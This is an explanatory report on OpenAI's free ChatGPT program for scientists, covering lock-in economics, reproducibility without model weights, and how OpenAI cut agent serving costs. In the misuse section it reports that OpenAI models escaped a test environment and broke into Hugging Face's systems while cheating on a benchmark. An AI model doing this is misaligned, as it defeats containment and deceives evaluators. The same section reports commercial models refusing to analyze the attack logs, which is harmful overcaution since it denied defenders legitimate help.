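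However, readers have to understand a result before they can build on it, and the October release gave them a lot to absorb. The mathematician Terence Tao has said that proofs are going from scarce to abundant, and warned that people's ability to verify and understand them may not keep up, 凤凰网 reported. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and mathematicians cannot question the model themselves about how it reached the others.

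OpenAI has put some money toward this problem. On October 15, the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of basic science, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI pledged $5 million, and its competitor Anthropic promised support worth the same amount, partly in computing and access to its Claude models. The foundation manages the grants, which pay for workshops, conferences and similar activities where mathematicians can check AI-written proofs, explain them and extend their methods. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented the gift as a response to mathematicians' anger. That anger may explain the timing, but the money is useful either way, because few mathematicians can drop their own research to study a company's papers.

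OpenAI's $5 million is small next to the task. After the withdrawals, the company's repository held 719 manuscripts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). If all the money went to studying them, it would come to about $7,000 per manuscript, roughly the list price of the tokens one of OpenAI's heaviest-using researchers consumes in a day. OpenAI has also promised the effort models and computing power. These could be worth more to mathematicians than the $5 million if they include the model that wrote the papers, but 凤凰网's account does not specify which models OpenAI will provide.

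## The case that the program makes researchers dependent on OpenAI

Sceptics see the free year as a way to win customers who will later find it hard to leave. Researchers get used to using ChatGPT every day, and their laboratories connect it to their data, write procedures around it and teach new students to work that way. When the award ends after 12 months, a laboratory must either pay OpenAI or take the time to rebuild its work around another product. Economists call the expense of leaving a switching cost, and the higher it is, the more OpenAI can charge before a customer goes elsewhere.

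According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is giving 100,000 scientists free AI*, unnamed sceptics expect OpenAI to hook researchers on a limited computing budget, learn from what they do and keep the most powerful computing for itself. The article added that getting a generation of scientists to think inside ChatGPT is "its own kind of ..." meaning a barrier against competitors.

Engadget's *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* (2026) suggested that scientists' dependence on OpenAI's tools could lead to revenue from for-profit research. On that view, OpenAI could profit even if universities never pay, because a doctoral student who learns to use ChatGPT may later ask for it at a drug company. Outlook Business described much the same strategy more favorably, as a way for AI companies to build long-term relationships with scientists.

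These are journalists' interpretations, and none of the three outlets quoted a participant who felt unable to leave. The first awards do not end until the summer of 2027, so participants have not yet faced the choice the argument depends on.

### Habits and workflows

Giving people free accounts does not always make them regular users. Roughly 47% of staff and students in the California State University system have activated their ChatGPT Edu accounts since the system first signed a contract in January 2025, according to The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026).

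Researchers in the program applied for it, so they are keen to use ChatGPT, but many of them probably used it regularly already, given how many scientists used it before the program began. A free year postpones the bill for someone who was already paying, but creates little new dependence. The sceptics' claim that free access creates dependence is more plausible for collaborators, especially doctoral students who start using ChatGPT because a supervisor gives them a seat.

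OpenAI encourages laboratories to build ChatGPT into their work through connectors and help from specialists. Although both are useful, they give a laboratory more to rebuild if it leaves. However, pilot participants used ChatGPT largely for reading and writing, which any good chatbot can handle.

Much of what a laboratory makes with ChatGPT is also easy to move to another service. Prompts are plain text, and skills are mostly written instructions. If Codex writes an analysis script in Python, a free programming language, the script will run without an OpenAI account. Older academic software was often harder to leave. A laboratory with years of scripts in MATLAB, a commercial programming language, needs a MATLAB license or a partly compatible substitute to keep running them.

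Stored conversations and shared projects can be hard to move, even for a laboratory that stays with the same company. The University of Maine System's *What is ChatGPT Edu* says that neither workspaces on ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's plan for companies, nor their content will transfer into the university's workspace. The system's *ChatGPT EDU FAQ* says that people with personal accounts can take their chat history and projects with them by changing their email address, unless the account already belongs to an organization's workspace. The free research accounts sit in a dedicated workspace, so they may well face the same obstacle. Anthropic's Claude has a similar limitation. The University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists* says that work saved in one Claude organization is not visible from another. A laboratory can avoid most of this trouble by keeping its prompts, scripts and notes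 in its own files from the start.

The need for testing also makes it harder to leave OpenAI. A laboratory that uses a model to sort microscope images needs to know how often the model gets them wrong, so it has to check again if it switches to a competitor. Laboratories that stay also have to check again when OpenAI changes its models. Its top model changed from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November, and a careful laboratory would have repeated its tests.

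### What happens when the free year ends

OpenAI does not explain on its help page whether a team's workspace closes, drops to the free version of ChatGPT or becomes a paid subscription when the award ends. Researchers who set up their own workspace would benefit from looking for renewal terms at checkout and putting the end date in a calendar.

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic is more explicit about its own free year for scientists, and its terms are the clearest example of the mechanism that worries the sceptics. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) requires a laboratory to provide a payment method even if all its seats are free. Unless the laboratory cancels in time, the plan renews automatically at whatever price then applies. Anthropic promises to email the account's administrator first, but a professor who overlooks the message could become a paying customer without deciding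 to.

Two of OpenAI's other free offers have time limits. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches Free ChatGPT for Teachers*, ChatGPT for Teachers is free until June 2027. The price may change after that, though OpenAI has said it intends to keep the product affordable and give schools advance notice. The Researcher Access Program gives academics up to $1,000 in API credits. These expire after a year and researchers cannot renew them, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants. Researchers who still need the API then have to find other funding.

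That money sometimes comes from the university. Washington University in St. Louis continues to subsidize ChatGPT Edu for selected faculty and for students who complete a short course on AI. Everyone else can request paid access. So a researcher whose award runs out may pay nothing, depending on the campus.

### What competitors offer scientists

On August 27, a month after OpenAI announced its program, Anthropic opened 10,000 one-year seats for scientists and said it planned to offer many more. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists*, standard seats are free and premium seats, which allow five times as much use, cost $15 a month. A laboratory can have up to 25 seats, compared with three in one of OpenAI's new grants. Only principal investigators, who lead research groups, can apply to Anthropic, so postdocs who qualify for their own OpenAI award usually need a supervisor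 to get them a seat.

Anthropic also includes API credits worth $20 a month for each standard seat and $100 for each premium one, up to $500 per laboratory. Five premium seats would cost $75 a month and come with the full $500 in credits. Larger projects can apply to a separate program, AI for Science, for up to $50,000 in credits. In October, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) named 20 foundations, institutions and research groups that had become partners in the program.

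Claude is a better substitute for ChatGPT in some fields than in others. In August, Anthropic limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models. Its stronger Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, because the answers could also help someone cause harm. Mathematicians could switch to Claude without that restriction. Biologists also get the most from OpenAI's ready-made skills, so they are probably the participants most likely to become dependent on OpenAI.

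The University of California, Los Angeles gives students free access to Google's Gemini chatbot and to greater use of Gemini Notebook, a research tool, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's awards, this student benefit is not designed for laboratories, but it means that a doctoral student there could have free access to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. Saha and colleagues showed with their proof that using several at once is practical.

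Free years are also a common way to sell software. *Anthropic is offering startups a free year of Claude Team* (Hale, 2026) describes a similar offer to young companies, which includes $1,000 in credits. This supports the sceptics' view that such offers have a commercial purpose. Because competitors use the same method, it is also harder for any one company to keep scientists to itself.

### A five-person laboratory in its thirteenth month

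Suppose a professor, a postdoc and three doctoral students joined the pilot on September 1, 2026, with five Pro-level seats. Their award ends on August 31, 2027, and in September they have to choose what to do next. The table shows their main options at current prices, using the University of Maryland's figures for the regular Claude plan.

| Option for five people | Monthly cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
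| ChatGPT Plus for everyone | $100 | $1,200 |
| ChatGPT Pro at $100 for two people, Plus for three | $260 | $3,120 |
| ChatGPT Pro at $200 for everyone, closest to the pilot award | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| Claude standard seats, scientists' price | $0 | $0 |
| Claude premium seats, scientists' price | $75 | $900 |
| Claude standard seats, regular price | $100 | $1,200 |
| Claude premium seats, regular price | $500 | $6,000 |

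Moving to Claude also takes time. If each of the five people needs two working days to transfer files, adapt procedures and repeat tests, and a day's work costs the laboratory $400, switching costs 5 × 2 × $400, or $4,000.

If Plus is enough for everyone, a free year of Claude saves the laboratory $1,200, which is much less than the cost of moving. The laboratory is better off staying with OpenAI and in that sense is locked in, but it pays only $1,200 a year. If everyone needs the $200 Pro plan, premium Claude seats at the scientists' price save $925 a month, which covers the cost of moving in less than five months, provided that Anthropic still has places and a premium seat can do the same work. The laboratory is therefore most likely to be locked in when its bill is small.

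The same numbers give a limit on how far OpenAI could raise its price. Spread over a three-year project and five people, $4,000 comes to about $22 per person per month. OpenAI could therefore raise Plus from $20 to about $42 before the laboratory would save money by moving to a regular $20 Claude seat. If moving took ten days per person, the limit would be about $131. The strength of the dependence argument rests largely on how many days moving takes, which neither The Next Web nor Engadget estimated.

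OpenAI would find it hard to use this power against scientists in particular, because Plus is the same plan it sells to the general public. A price increase aimed at laboratories would also drive away customers who could leave easily. OpenAI's costs are falling, though it still charges $20 for Plus. Teams that join now will face a smaller bill because they will have only three Plus seats to replace.

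### What happened with university contracts

Cal State offers the best evidence for the sceptics. It paid $16.9 million for its first 18 months of ChatGPT Edu, from what its chancellor called "one-time funds," according to the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). In May 2026 it renewed for three years at $13 million a year, Local News Matters (2026) reported. The average monthly cost rose by about 15%, from roughly $940,000 to $1.08 million, while the system faced $144 million in budget cuts. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* that more than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni had signed a petition against renewal.

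So a temporary expense became a continuing one at a higher price, as the sceptics would predict. But Cal State had paid from the beginning, so the arrangement did not begin with a free trial. Customers may also renew because they like a product. Two professors at Chico State, Nik Janos and Zach Justus, defended the contract, arguing that some students would otherwise have to use the free version of ChatGPT, with more limits and weaker data protection.

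The named critics of Cal State's contract with OpenAI mostly made arguments that weren't about dependence. Martha Kenney, a professor at San Francisco State, said that general-purpose chatbots were poorly suited to producing reliable, sourced knowledge and that Cal State could not afford them now. Her colleague Martha Lincoln worried that providing ChatGPT implied it was safe for everyone. These objections could be right even if Cal State were free to leave the contract.

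The University of California got a much lower price than Cal State when it signed a one-year, $1.2 million agreement with OpenAI in November. Faisal (2026), in *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex*, reported that the agreement covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 employees, or about $2 per person, compared with about $24 at Cal State. The two contracts may allow different amounts of use, so the difference could be smaller than it appears. Even so, some of the university's campuses had been buying ChatGPT Edu since 2024, but OpenAI evidently did not treat them as captive customers.

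A sceptic could answer that the low price is meant to draw the university in, and that its dependence will be tested when the agreement expires in December 2027. The university may be in a strong bargaining position by then. It is discussing an expansion of its own AI alternatives, partly to save money, according to LAist's *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). Large customers can also use the competition between AI companies to get better terms. Constantin (2026) reported on December 4, in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*, that state agencies would get ChatGPT with no fee per user and half-price usage, months after a similar deal for Claude.

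A single laboratory cannot negotiate like that, but it can use the plans these companies compete to sell. Competition is less help to researchers who come to depend on AI in general. A doctoral student who has always had an agent to write analysis code could probably move from ChatGPT to Claude within days, but might struggle to do the work without an agent. A supervisor can guard against this by having students write and check some of their own analyses during the free year.

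## The case that AI researchers need the models themselves, not accounts

A more basic objection to the program comes from researchers who study AI itself, many of whom need the models rather than accounts. Axios reported at launch that people in the field had asked for model weights and training data, and that the program offered neither. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run, inspect and modify the model. OpenAI accepts applications from computer scientists, so many AI researchers can get a free account, but with it they see only what any subscriber sees.

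### Four levels of access

Suppose a researcher gives a model 200 chemistry questions and it gets 30 wrong. The researcher might want to repeat the test a year later, or find out why the model missed a particular question. They might also want to know whether the questions were in the model's training data, because a model can do well on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) by reproducing memorized answers.

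| Access | Repeat the test a year later | Explain a wrong answer | Check for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT account | Unlikely, because the product keeps changing | Only by trying other questions | Hints only |
| API | Roughly, until the company retires that version | Controlled tests, sometimes with a few probabilities | Hints, from many more attempts |
| Downloaded weights | Yes, with a saved copy and the same setup | Often, by examining the model's internal activity | Better evidence, but rarely proof |
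| Weights, training data and code | Yes, and in principle the training too | Often, and sometimes back to the text behind the error | Yes, by searching the data |

In ChatGPT, the model works alongside hidden instructions, filters, web search and sometimes a memory of the user's past chats. Any of these could cause a wrong answer. Researchers can observe the whole product but can't tell how much of its behavior comes from the model, which Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call the credit assignment problem in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) gives the example of simulations in which models play people, where a hidden safety instruction could stop a simulated person from doing what the experimenter wants to study. An API removes some of these layers, but the company can still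 add others that the researcher can't see.

Weights also give researchers information that the model's text does not. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and then the software picks one. Suppose the right answer was sodium and the model wrote potassium. If sodium had a probability of 45%, the error was a near miss, but if it had 0.01%, the model has probably learned something false. If researchers ask ChatGPT how confident it is, the number it writes may not match these probabilities. Some APIs report a few of them, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no current closed model that gives researchers all of them.

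A researcher who has the weights can also record the network's internal activity as it processes the question, change part of that activity, and see whether the answer changes. This is how researchers find which internal step produced an error.

Weights are less useful for detecting test questions that leaked into the training data. With only an account, a researcher can type the first half of a question and see whether the model completes it word for word. If it does, the question was probably in the training data, but a failure to complete it shows little. With the weights, the researcher can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the exact wording and to a paraphrase, but searching for the question directly requires the training data itself.

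*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by four to six months on public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on benchmarks whose questions were private. Leaked questions could explain the difference, but so could developers tuning their models to well-known tests.

Most developers that publish weights keep the training data to themselves. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) says that open weights "provide only the finished artifact." The developers of the Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM model families also publish the data and training code. Researchers who choose these models can check for leaks properly, but have to give up the abilities of the leading models.

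### Why results from closed models expire

A company can change a closed model without announcing it. Even an edit to the model's hidden instructions can alter results, because models are very sensitive to their instructions. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to decide whether numbers were prime. Performance varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. If a researcher repeats an experiment and gets a different result, they can't tell whether the first result was a fluke or the model changed.

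Once a company retires a model, outside researchers can no longer repeat experiments that used it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how often this affects medical research. They used GPT-4o to extract model names from the abstracts of papers and then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common models. Of 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, 42% involved a model that its developer had retired before publication or planned to retire within two years of it. OpenAI's models accounted for about two-thirds of all mentions.

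OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and, as of July 2026, planned to retire it on December 11, 2026, about 16 months after its release. At least 170 papers in the sample used it, and a reader who doubts one of them may soon be unable to rerun its experiments. The 42% figure refers to disappearing models, not false findings, and companies sometimes change their retirement schedules.

Participants in OpenAI's program face the same problem because the company often replaces its models. Their awards also end after a year, so anyone who wants to repeat a test after that will need to pay for an account, and the model may no longer exist.

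Downloaded weights stay the same if the researcher keeps a copy. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that relied on a hosting service instead. A month after the measurements, the service withdrew four of the eight models in the main comparison, including Gemma 3, which has open weights. Anyone with a saved copy of Gemma 3 could still run it. Differences in hardware and software can also change a model's output, so researchers need to record which they used.

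Companies could solve much of this without releasing any weights. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that companies let users choose an exact version and promise to keep old versions available for a reasonable period, but they knew of no company that gave such assurances. In the meantime, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that studies of commercial models include at least one open-source model, so that others can repeat part of the work if the commercial service disappears.

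### The misuse argument

OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse, Axios reported. If someone asks ChatGPT for help with a cyberattack, OpenAI can refuse, close the account or tighten its filters. It can't do this with a model that people have downloaded. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July that developers find it very difficult to put guardrails on open-weight models or monitor their use, and can't withdraw the weights after release.

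The risk of misuse is a serious argument against releasing the weights of the strongest models. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems without a human directing each step. There is also evidence that safeguards on open models can be weak. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it helped with attacks without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It was much less capable at such tasks than the leading American models, which limits the harm it could do.

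Restrictions can also hinder defenders. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that commercial models refused to analyze the attack logs because of security concerns, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself.

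The misuse argument is much weaker for old models. More than 2,400 papers in Wolfrath and colleagues' sample used GPT-4, which OpenAI planned to retire in October 2026. Publishing GPT-4's weights would let researchers repeat those studies, and it would probably give attackers little they can't already download, because newer open-weight models are far more capable. The argument also hardly applies to checking whether benchmark questions leaked into the training data. OpenAI could tell a chemist whether a set of questions was in the data without publishing the data, and the answer wouldn't help a hacker.

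Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy too. Old weights could reveal design choices to competitors, and OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to models that nobody else has.

### The open-weights letter that OpenAI signed

OpenAI has publicly supported open weights in general. Days before announcing the program, it signed an open letter dated July 24, which appears on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights help universities build on advanced models without training one from scratch, and "allow a broad community of researchers and developers to examine their behavior." They warned that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, but acknowledged that developers lose control of weights after releasing them. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed.

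AI researchers have been arguing much of this, but the letter doesn't commit its signatories to releasing a model. It urges policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison read it as an attempt to discourage the US government from banning or limiting open-weight models. OpenAI can oppose such a ban and still keep its best models closed, so its signature is weak evidence of what it will release.

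Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei agreed with much of it and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, but he wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that openness necessarily favors defenders. He worried that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years to deploy.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

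OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It used methods similar to those behind o4-mini, one of its commercial models, to train them to reason and use tools, so they are useful for studying how OpenAI's methods shape a model. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also trained a version on dangerous skills, such as planning cyberattacks, to test what a malicious user could do with the weights. The models handle only text, and their knowledge ends in June 2024. OpenAI listed no open-weight successor among its releases between July 9 and November 4, 2026.

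Other companies offer much stronger open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model from 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in computer security.

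A lag of a few months matters little for most research on how language models work. Researchers can learn a lot from Kimi about how models do arithmetic or why they invent citations. But to find out why Astra behaved in a particular way, they need Astra itself, because another model may reach the same answer differently.

Size is often a bigger obstacle than age. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. Even at one byte each, storing them would take 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, and few university laboratories own that many.

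### Shared computers and protected access

Two public computing projects, the US National Deep Inference Fabric and its European counterpart, give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models, according to Michaelov and colleagues. A doctoral student can therefore study the internals of a large model without owning the hardware to run it.

The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government program, awards computing resources that researchers can use for models of their choice. It was the only computing program run by a public agency among the ten access programs that Lavinda (2026) compared in September in *After the Award*. Combined with open weights, a grant of computing time comes much closer to what AI researchers have asked for than a ChatGPT account does, but it takes more work because they have to set up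 and run the model. Lavinda also found that the public terms of eight or nine of the ten programs did not clearly establish that a winner could start the intended work without further action by the university.

Neither public program opens up OpenAI's closed models. A company can offer protected access to such models, showing selected outsiders more than the public sees without letting them keep a copy. They might test a version with fewer filters or run their analyses on the company's computers. This would reduce the risk of misuse, but it gives the company power over the people who evaluate it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* points out that even when evaluators use ordinary API access, a company may monitor their work and be able to cut them off.

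OpenAI's Researcher Access Program only provides credits to pay for publicly available models through the API. OpenAI lists interpretability among the topics it wants to support, including how its models work "mechanistically," but researchers can't examine a closed model's internal activity through an API. The credits are better suited to other topics on the list, such as whether typos or rephrasing affect a model's answers. Safety researchers are also still subject to OpenAI's usage policies, and have to appeal if they think it has suspended them by mistake.

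### Research that an account can support

A closed model is good enough when other people can check the result without it. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for producing solutions that people can verify, including mathematical proofs, and for showing that at least one system can do a task. A reader can check Saha and colleagues' proof without the version of ChatGPT that helped write it. The same is true of an analysis script written by Codex. Much of what scientists do with ChatGPT is either checkable work like this or ordinary reading and writing, so the program can serve most of its intended users without giving them model weights.

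An account is also suitable for some research on AI. Researchers studying how ChatGPT affects students should use ChatGPT, because that is what the students use. A single documented case can be enough to show that a product can give a dangerous answer.

ChatGPT access becomes a problem when researchers use the model itself as a measuring instrument, which can happen in any science. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT models' performance varied over 18 months on the same task, predicting a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity. A materials scientist who uses ChatGPT to screen 10,000 compounds this winter may therefore be unable to screen another 1,000 the same way next winter. That scientist qualifies for the program but would be safer with an open-weight model.

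A free account can't replace the model itself for research on the model's internal mechanisms or training data, but it can still help with that research. For example, an interpretability researcher could have Codex write the code for experiments on Kimi.

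## How OpenAI lowered the cost of running its agents

An agent costs more to run than a chatbot mainly because the harness sends the model the entire, growing context at every step. The model keeps nothing between requests, so each request has to repeat the instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's files and all the earlier results.

Suppose a task starts with 20,000 tokens, and each of its 50 requests adds 2,000 tokens of model output and tool results to the context. The first request sends 20,000 tokens, the second 22,000 and the last 118,000. The 50 requests send 3.45 million tokens in total, but only 118,000 of those are new. A task with 100 requests would send 11.9 million, more than three times as many, because the additional 50 requests have the longest contexts.

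At GPT-6.2 Sol's normal price of $2 per million input tokens, the 50-request task would cost $6.90 for input alone. A ChatGPT subscriber isn't charged this amount, but OpenAI still has to supply the computing. On July 29, the day it announced the program, OpenAI published *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), which explains how it reduced such costs in the servers that run the models and in the harness behind Codex and ChatGPT Work. These savings may help pay for the free accounts.

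### Storing earlier computation

A language model computes sets of numbers called keys and values for every token in its context. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to find which parts of the text are relevant, then uses the matching values. An earlier token's keys and values stay the same when more text follows it, so a server can store them in a KV cache and reuse them.

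Prompt caching extends the idea from one response to many requests. If a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the server loads the stored keys and values for that shared text, called the prefix, and computes only the rest. In the worked example, the server computes keys and values for 2,000 tokens in the second request instead of 22,000.

OpenAI passes much of this saving on to developers. On GPT-5.6, a cached token costs a tenth of the normal input price, and storing new tokens for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times that price, according to OpenAI's developer guide. The task would therefore cost the same as 480,700 tokens at the normal price instead of 3.45 million, a saving of 86%. On the GPT-6.2 models, cached tokens cost a twentieth of the normal price, which raises the saving to 91% and cuts the bill on GPT-6.2 Sol from $6.90 to $0.63. When OpenAI introduced prompt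 caching for GPT-4o and o1-preview, the discount was 50%, which would have saved about 48% on the same task.

Caching works only if the prefix matches from the first token. If a harness put the current time at the top of every request, no request would match the one before. On the default settings, each request would also incur the storage surcharge on its whole context, so the task would cost $8.63 on GPT-6.2 Sol, more than without caching.

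OpenAI designed its harness around this rule. The harness adds new messages and results to the end of the context, never edits what came before, and lists tools in a fixed order. Settings that might change during a task, such as which actions need the user's approval, take effect when the harness runs a command, so they don't have to appear in the tool descriptions.

OpenAI reports "high" cache use in Codex and ChatGPT Work but gives no percentage. Its developer guide mentions one agent that drew more than 90% of its input tokens from the cache. The worked example, which assumes nothing goes wrong, reaches about 97%. Savings can be smaller for software that already caches reasonably well. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) quotes an engineer at the startup Ploy, which cut its uncached input by 28% by marking more carefully where the reusable text ended.

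The stored numbers take up scarce memory on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, says the numbers can be moved to storage attached to the GPU when memory is full, so that they last up to 24 hours. By default, OpenAI guarantees the cached price for only 30 minutes after the last use. If a geneticist using the API spends an hour checking histograms before replying to an agent, the model may have to process the entire context again. For the 118,000 tokens at the end of the worked example, that would cost about 30 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol instead of one cent.

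### Spreading work across machines

OpenAI also loses money when some of its chips sit idle while others have a backlog. It reduces this waste through load balancing. It chooses a region and a type of chip for each request, then one of many running copies of the model, and finally divides the work among that copy's chips.

The last step matters because the chips often have to wait for one another. If eight GPUs share a calculation and seven finish in 10 milliseconds while the eighth takes 15, the seven are idle for a third of the time. Moving some of the slow chip's work to the others lets the whole calculation finish sooner.

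The least busy copy of the model may be on a machine that doesn't have the stored keys and values for a request, so it would have to process the whole context from the beginning. OpenAI's system chooses a copy based on current load, the length of the context and where a matching cache entry is. According to OpenAI's developer guide, above about 15 requests a minute, some traffic may overflow to machines without the stored prefix.

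OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze its traffic, find sources of imbalance and test new ways of routing requests. The company wrote that these changes alone "dramatically reduced" the cost of serving its models, but gave no figure.

The best way to set up each machine also depends on the work it does. Processing a long new prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, because the model can handle many tokens at once. Writing a reply takes a lot of memory reads, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each one. A server can write replies for many users together, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. But each user's KV cache takes up memory, so long contexts leave room for fewer users.

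A server that handles short questions needs different settings from one that handles agents with 100,000-token contexts. OpenAI's engineers used to rely on rough rules because there were too many combinations to test. With Sol, they could generate and test settings for each kind of workload. OpenAI did not report how much this saved.

### Rewriting the GPU kernels

A kernel is a program that carries out one of the model's mathematical operations on a GPU. GPUs do arithmetic much faster than they fetch numbers from memory, so a badly organized kernel spends much of its time waiting for data. Suppose one kernel multiplies two large tables of numbers and writes the result to memory, and the next kernel reads that result back to add a number to every entry. A single kernel can do both steps while the numbers are still on the chip, without writing the first result to memory and reading it back.

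OpenAI had Sol look for calculations that the servers could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. Sol then rewrote kernels in Triton and Gluon, two open-source GPU programming languages that OpenAI maintains. According to OpenAI, this work and Sol's other kernel improvements cut end-to-end serving costs by 20%. A 20% cut means the same hardware can do 25% more work.

A faulty kernel can be worse than a slow one because it may return slightly wrong numbers without crashing, and the model's answers may then deteriorate in ways that are hard to notice. Kernels are hard to test because computers round fractions, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. OpenAI says it has invested heavily in tools that check the kernels Sol writes, including an open-source one called FpSan.

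### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding reduces how often the main model has to run. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in parallel. This takes only a little longer than producing one token, because the chip reads the main model's weights once for the whole group. The system keeps the proposed tokens up to the first mistake, then adds the main model's own next token.

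For example, the draft model might propose "expressed in the liver" where the main model would have written "expressed in the kidney." If each word is one token, the system keeps the first three and replaces "liver" with "kidney," so a single run of the main model yields four tokens. Bad guesses waste some computation, but they don't appear in the answer because the main model checks each one.

If the main model accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, and the draft model proposes *k* tokens at a time, the expected number of tokens per check is

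1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*k* = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*)

The 1 stands for the token that every check yields. A check yields a second token if the main model accepts the first proposal, which happens with probability *a*. It yields a third if the model accepts the first two, which happens with probability *a*² if the chances are independent, and so on.

If the draft model proposes four tokens at a time, raising the acceptance rate from 0.80 to 0.87 increases the expected yield from 3.36 tokens to 3.86, or about 15%. Doubling the draft to eight tokens at an acceptance rate of 0.80 increases the yield only to 4.33, because later tokens count only if all the earlier ones are accepted.

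A draft model that uses less computation can also help. If drafting each token takes 5% as much computation as a run of the main model, drafting four tokens adds 20% to the computation for each check. Halving the computation used for drafting would give about 9% more tokens for the same total computation, even if the drafts were no more accurate.

Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. OpenAI reported that the resulting changes increased "token-generation efficiency" by more than 15%. It did not define this measure or disclose the acceptance rate, the length of the drafts or the performance before the changes. OpenAI also did not specify the starting point, hardware or time period for the 20% cut in serving costs.

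Producing 15% more tokens for the same money lowers the cost per token by 13%. Combined with the 20% cut, that saves about 30%, not 35%, and only if both gains apply in full to every token. Speculative decoding speeds up writing but not the reading of new input, so the two measures together probably save less for an agent that reads far more than it writes.

### A harness that repeats less

The harness can save money by keeping unnecessary text out of the context before a request reaches a GPU. OpenAI's harness no longer loads the full description of every tool and skill at the start of a task. It makes them searchable and adds the details only when the model needs them.

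This matters for researchers because they may have dozens of scientific add-ons installed. If the instructions for each of the 75 life-science skills were 1,000 tokens long, loading all of them would add 75,000 tokens to every request. Over 50 requests, that would add 3.75 million tokens, more than the total in the worked example.

The harness also limits each tool result to 10,000 tokens unless the model specifies a different limit. Without a cap, a script that accidentally printed 100,000 tokens of raw data at the tenth step would add that text to each of the 40 remaining requests, for a total of 4 million tokens. The cap would reduce this to 400,000, but the omitted data may include something the researcher needed.

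Other changes save time. An extra second on each request delays a 30-request task by half a minute. In *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale*, Eng Leadership's interview with three OpenAI engineers, Steve Coffey explained that the harness used to send the entire conversation over the network at every step. It now keeps one connection open and sends only what is new, while the server holds the rest, which makes tasks finish about 40% faster. The engineers also found that some servers had outdated processors that needed about twice as much capacity for the same work. Moving to newer ones shortened the wait for the first token by 20%.

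Sending less data over the network does not shorten the model's context. Developers still pay a low price for cached tokens, which also count toward the limit on how many tokens they can send per minute. Eng Leadership therefore overstated the savings when it told readers that a repeated prefix won't add to their token usage.

### Retained reasoning and compaction

A model like GPT-5.6 writes reasoning that users do not see before it answers or calls a tool. If the harness deletes this reasoning after each step, the model has to work through the same problem again in the next step. This is expensive because developers pay five or six times as much for output as for uncached input on OpenAI's main models. Retained reasoning avoids the repetition by keeping the earlier text in the context.

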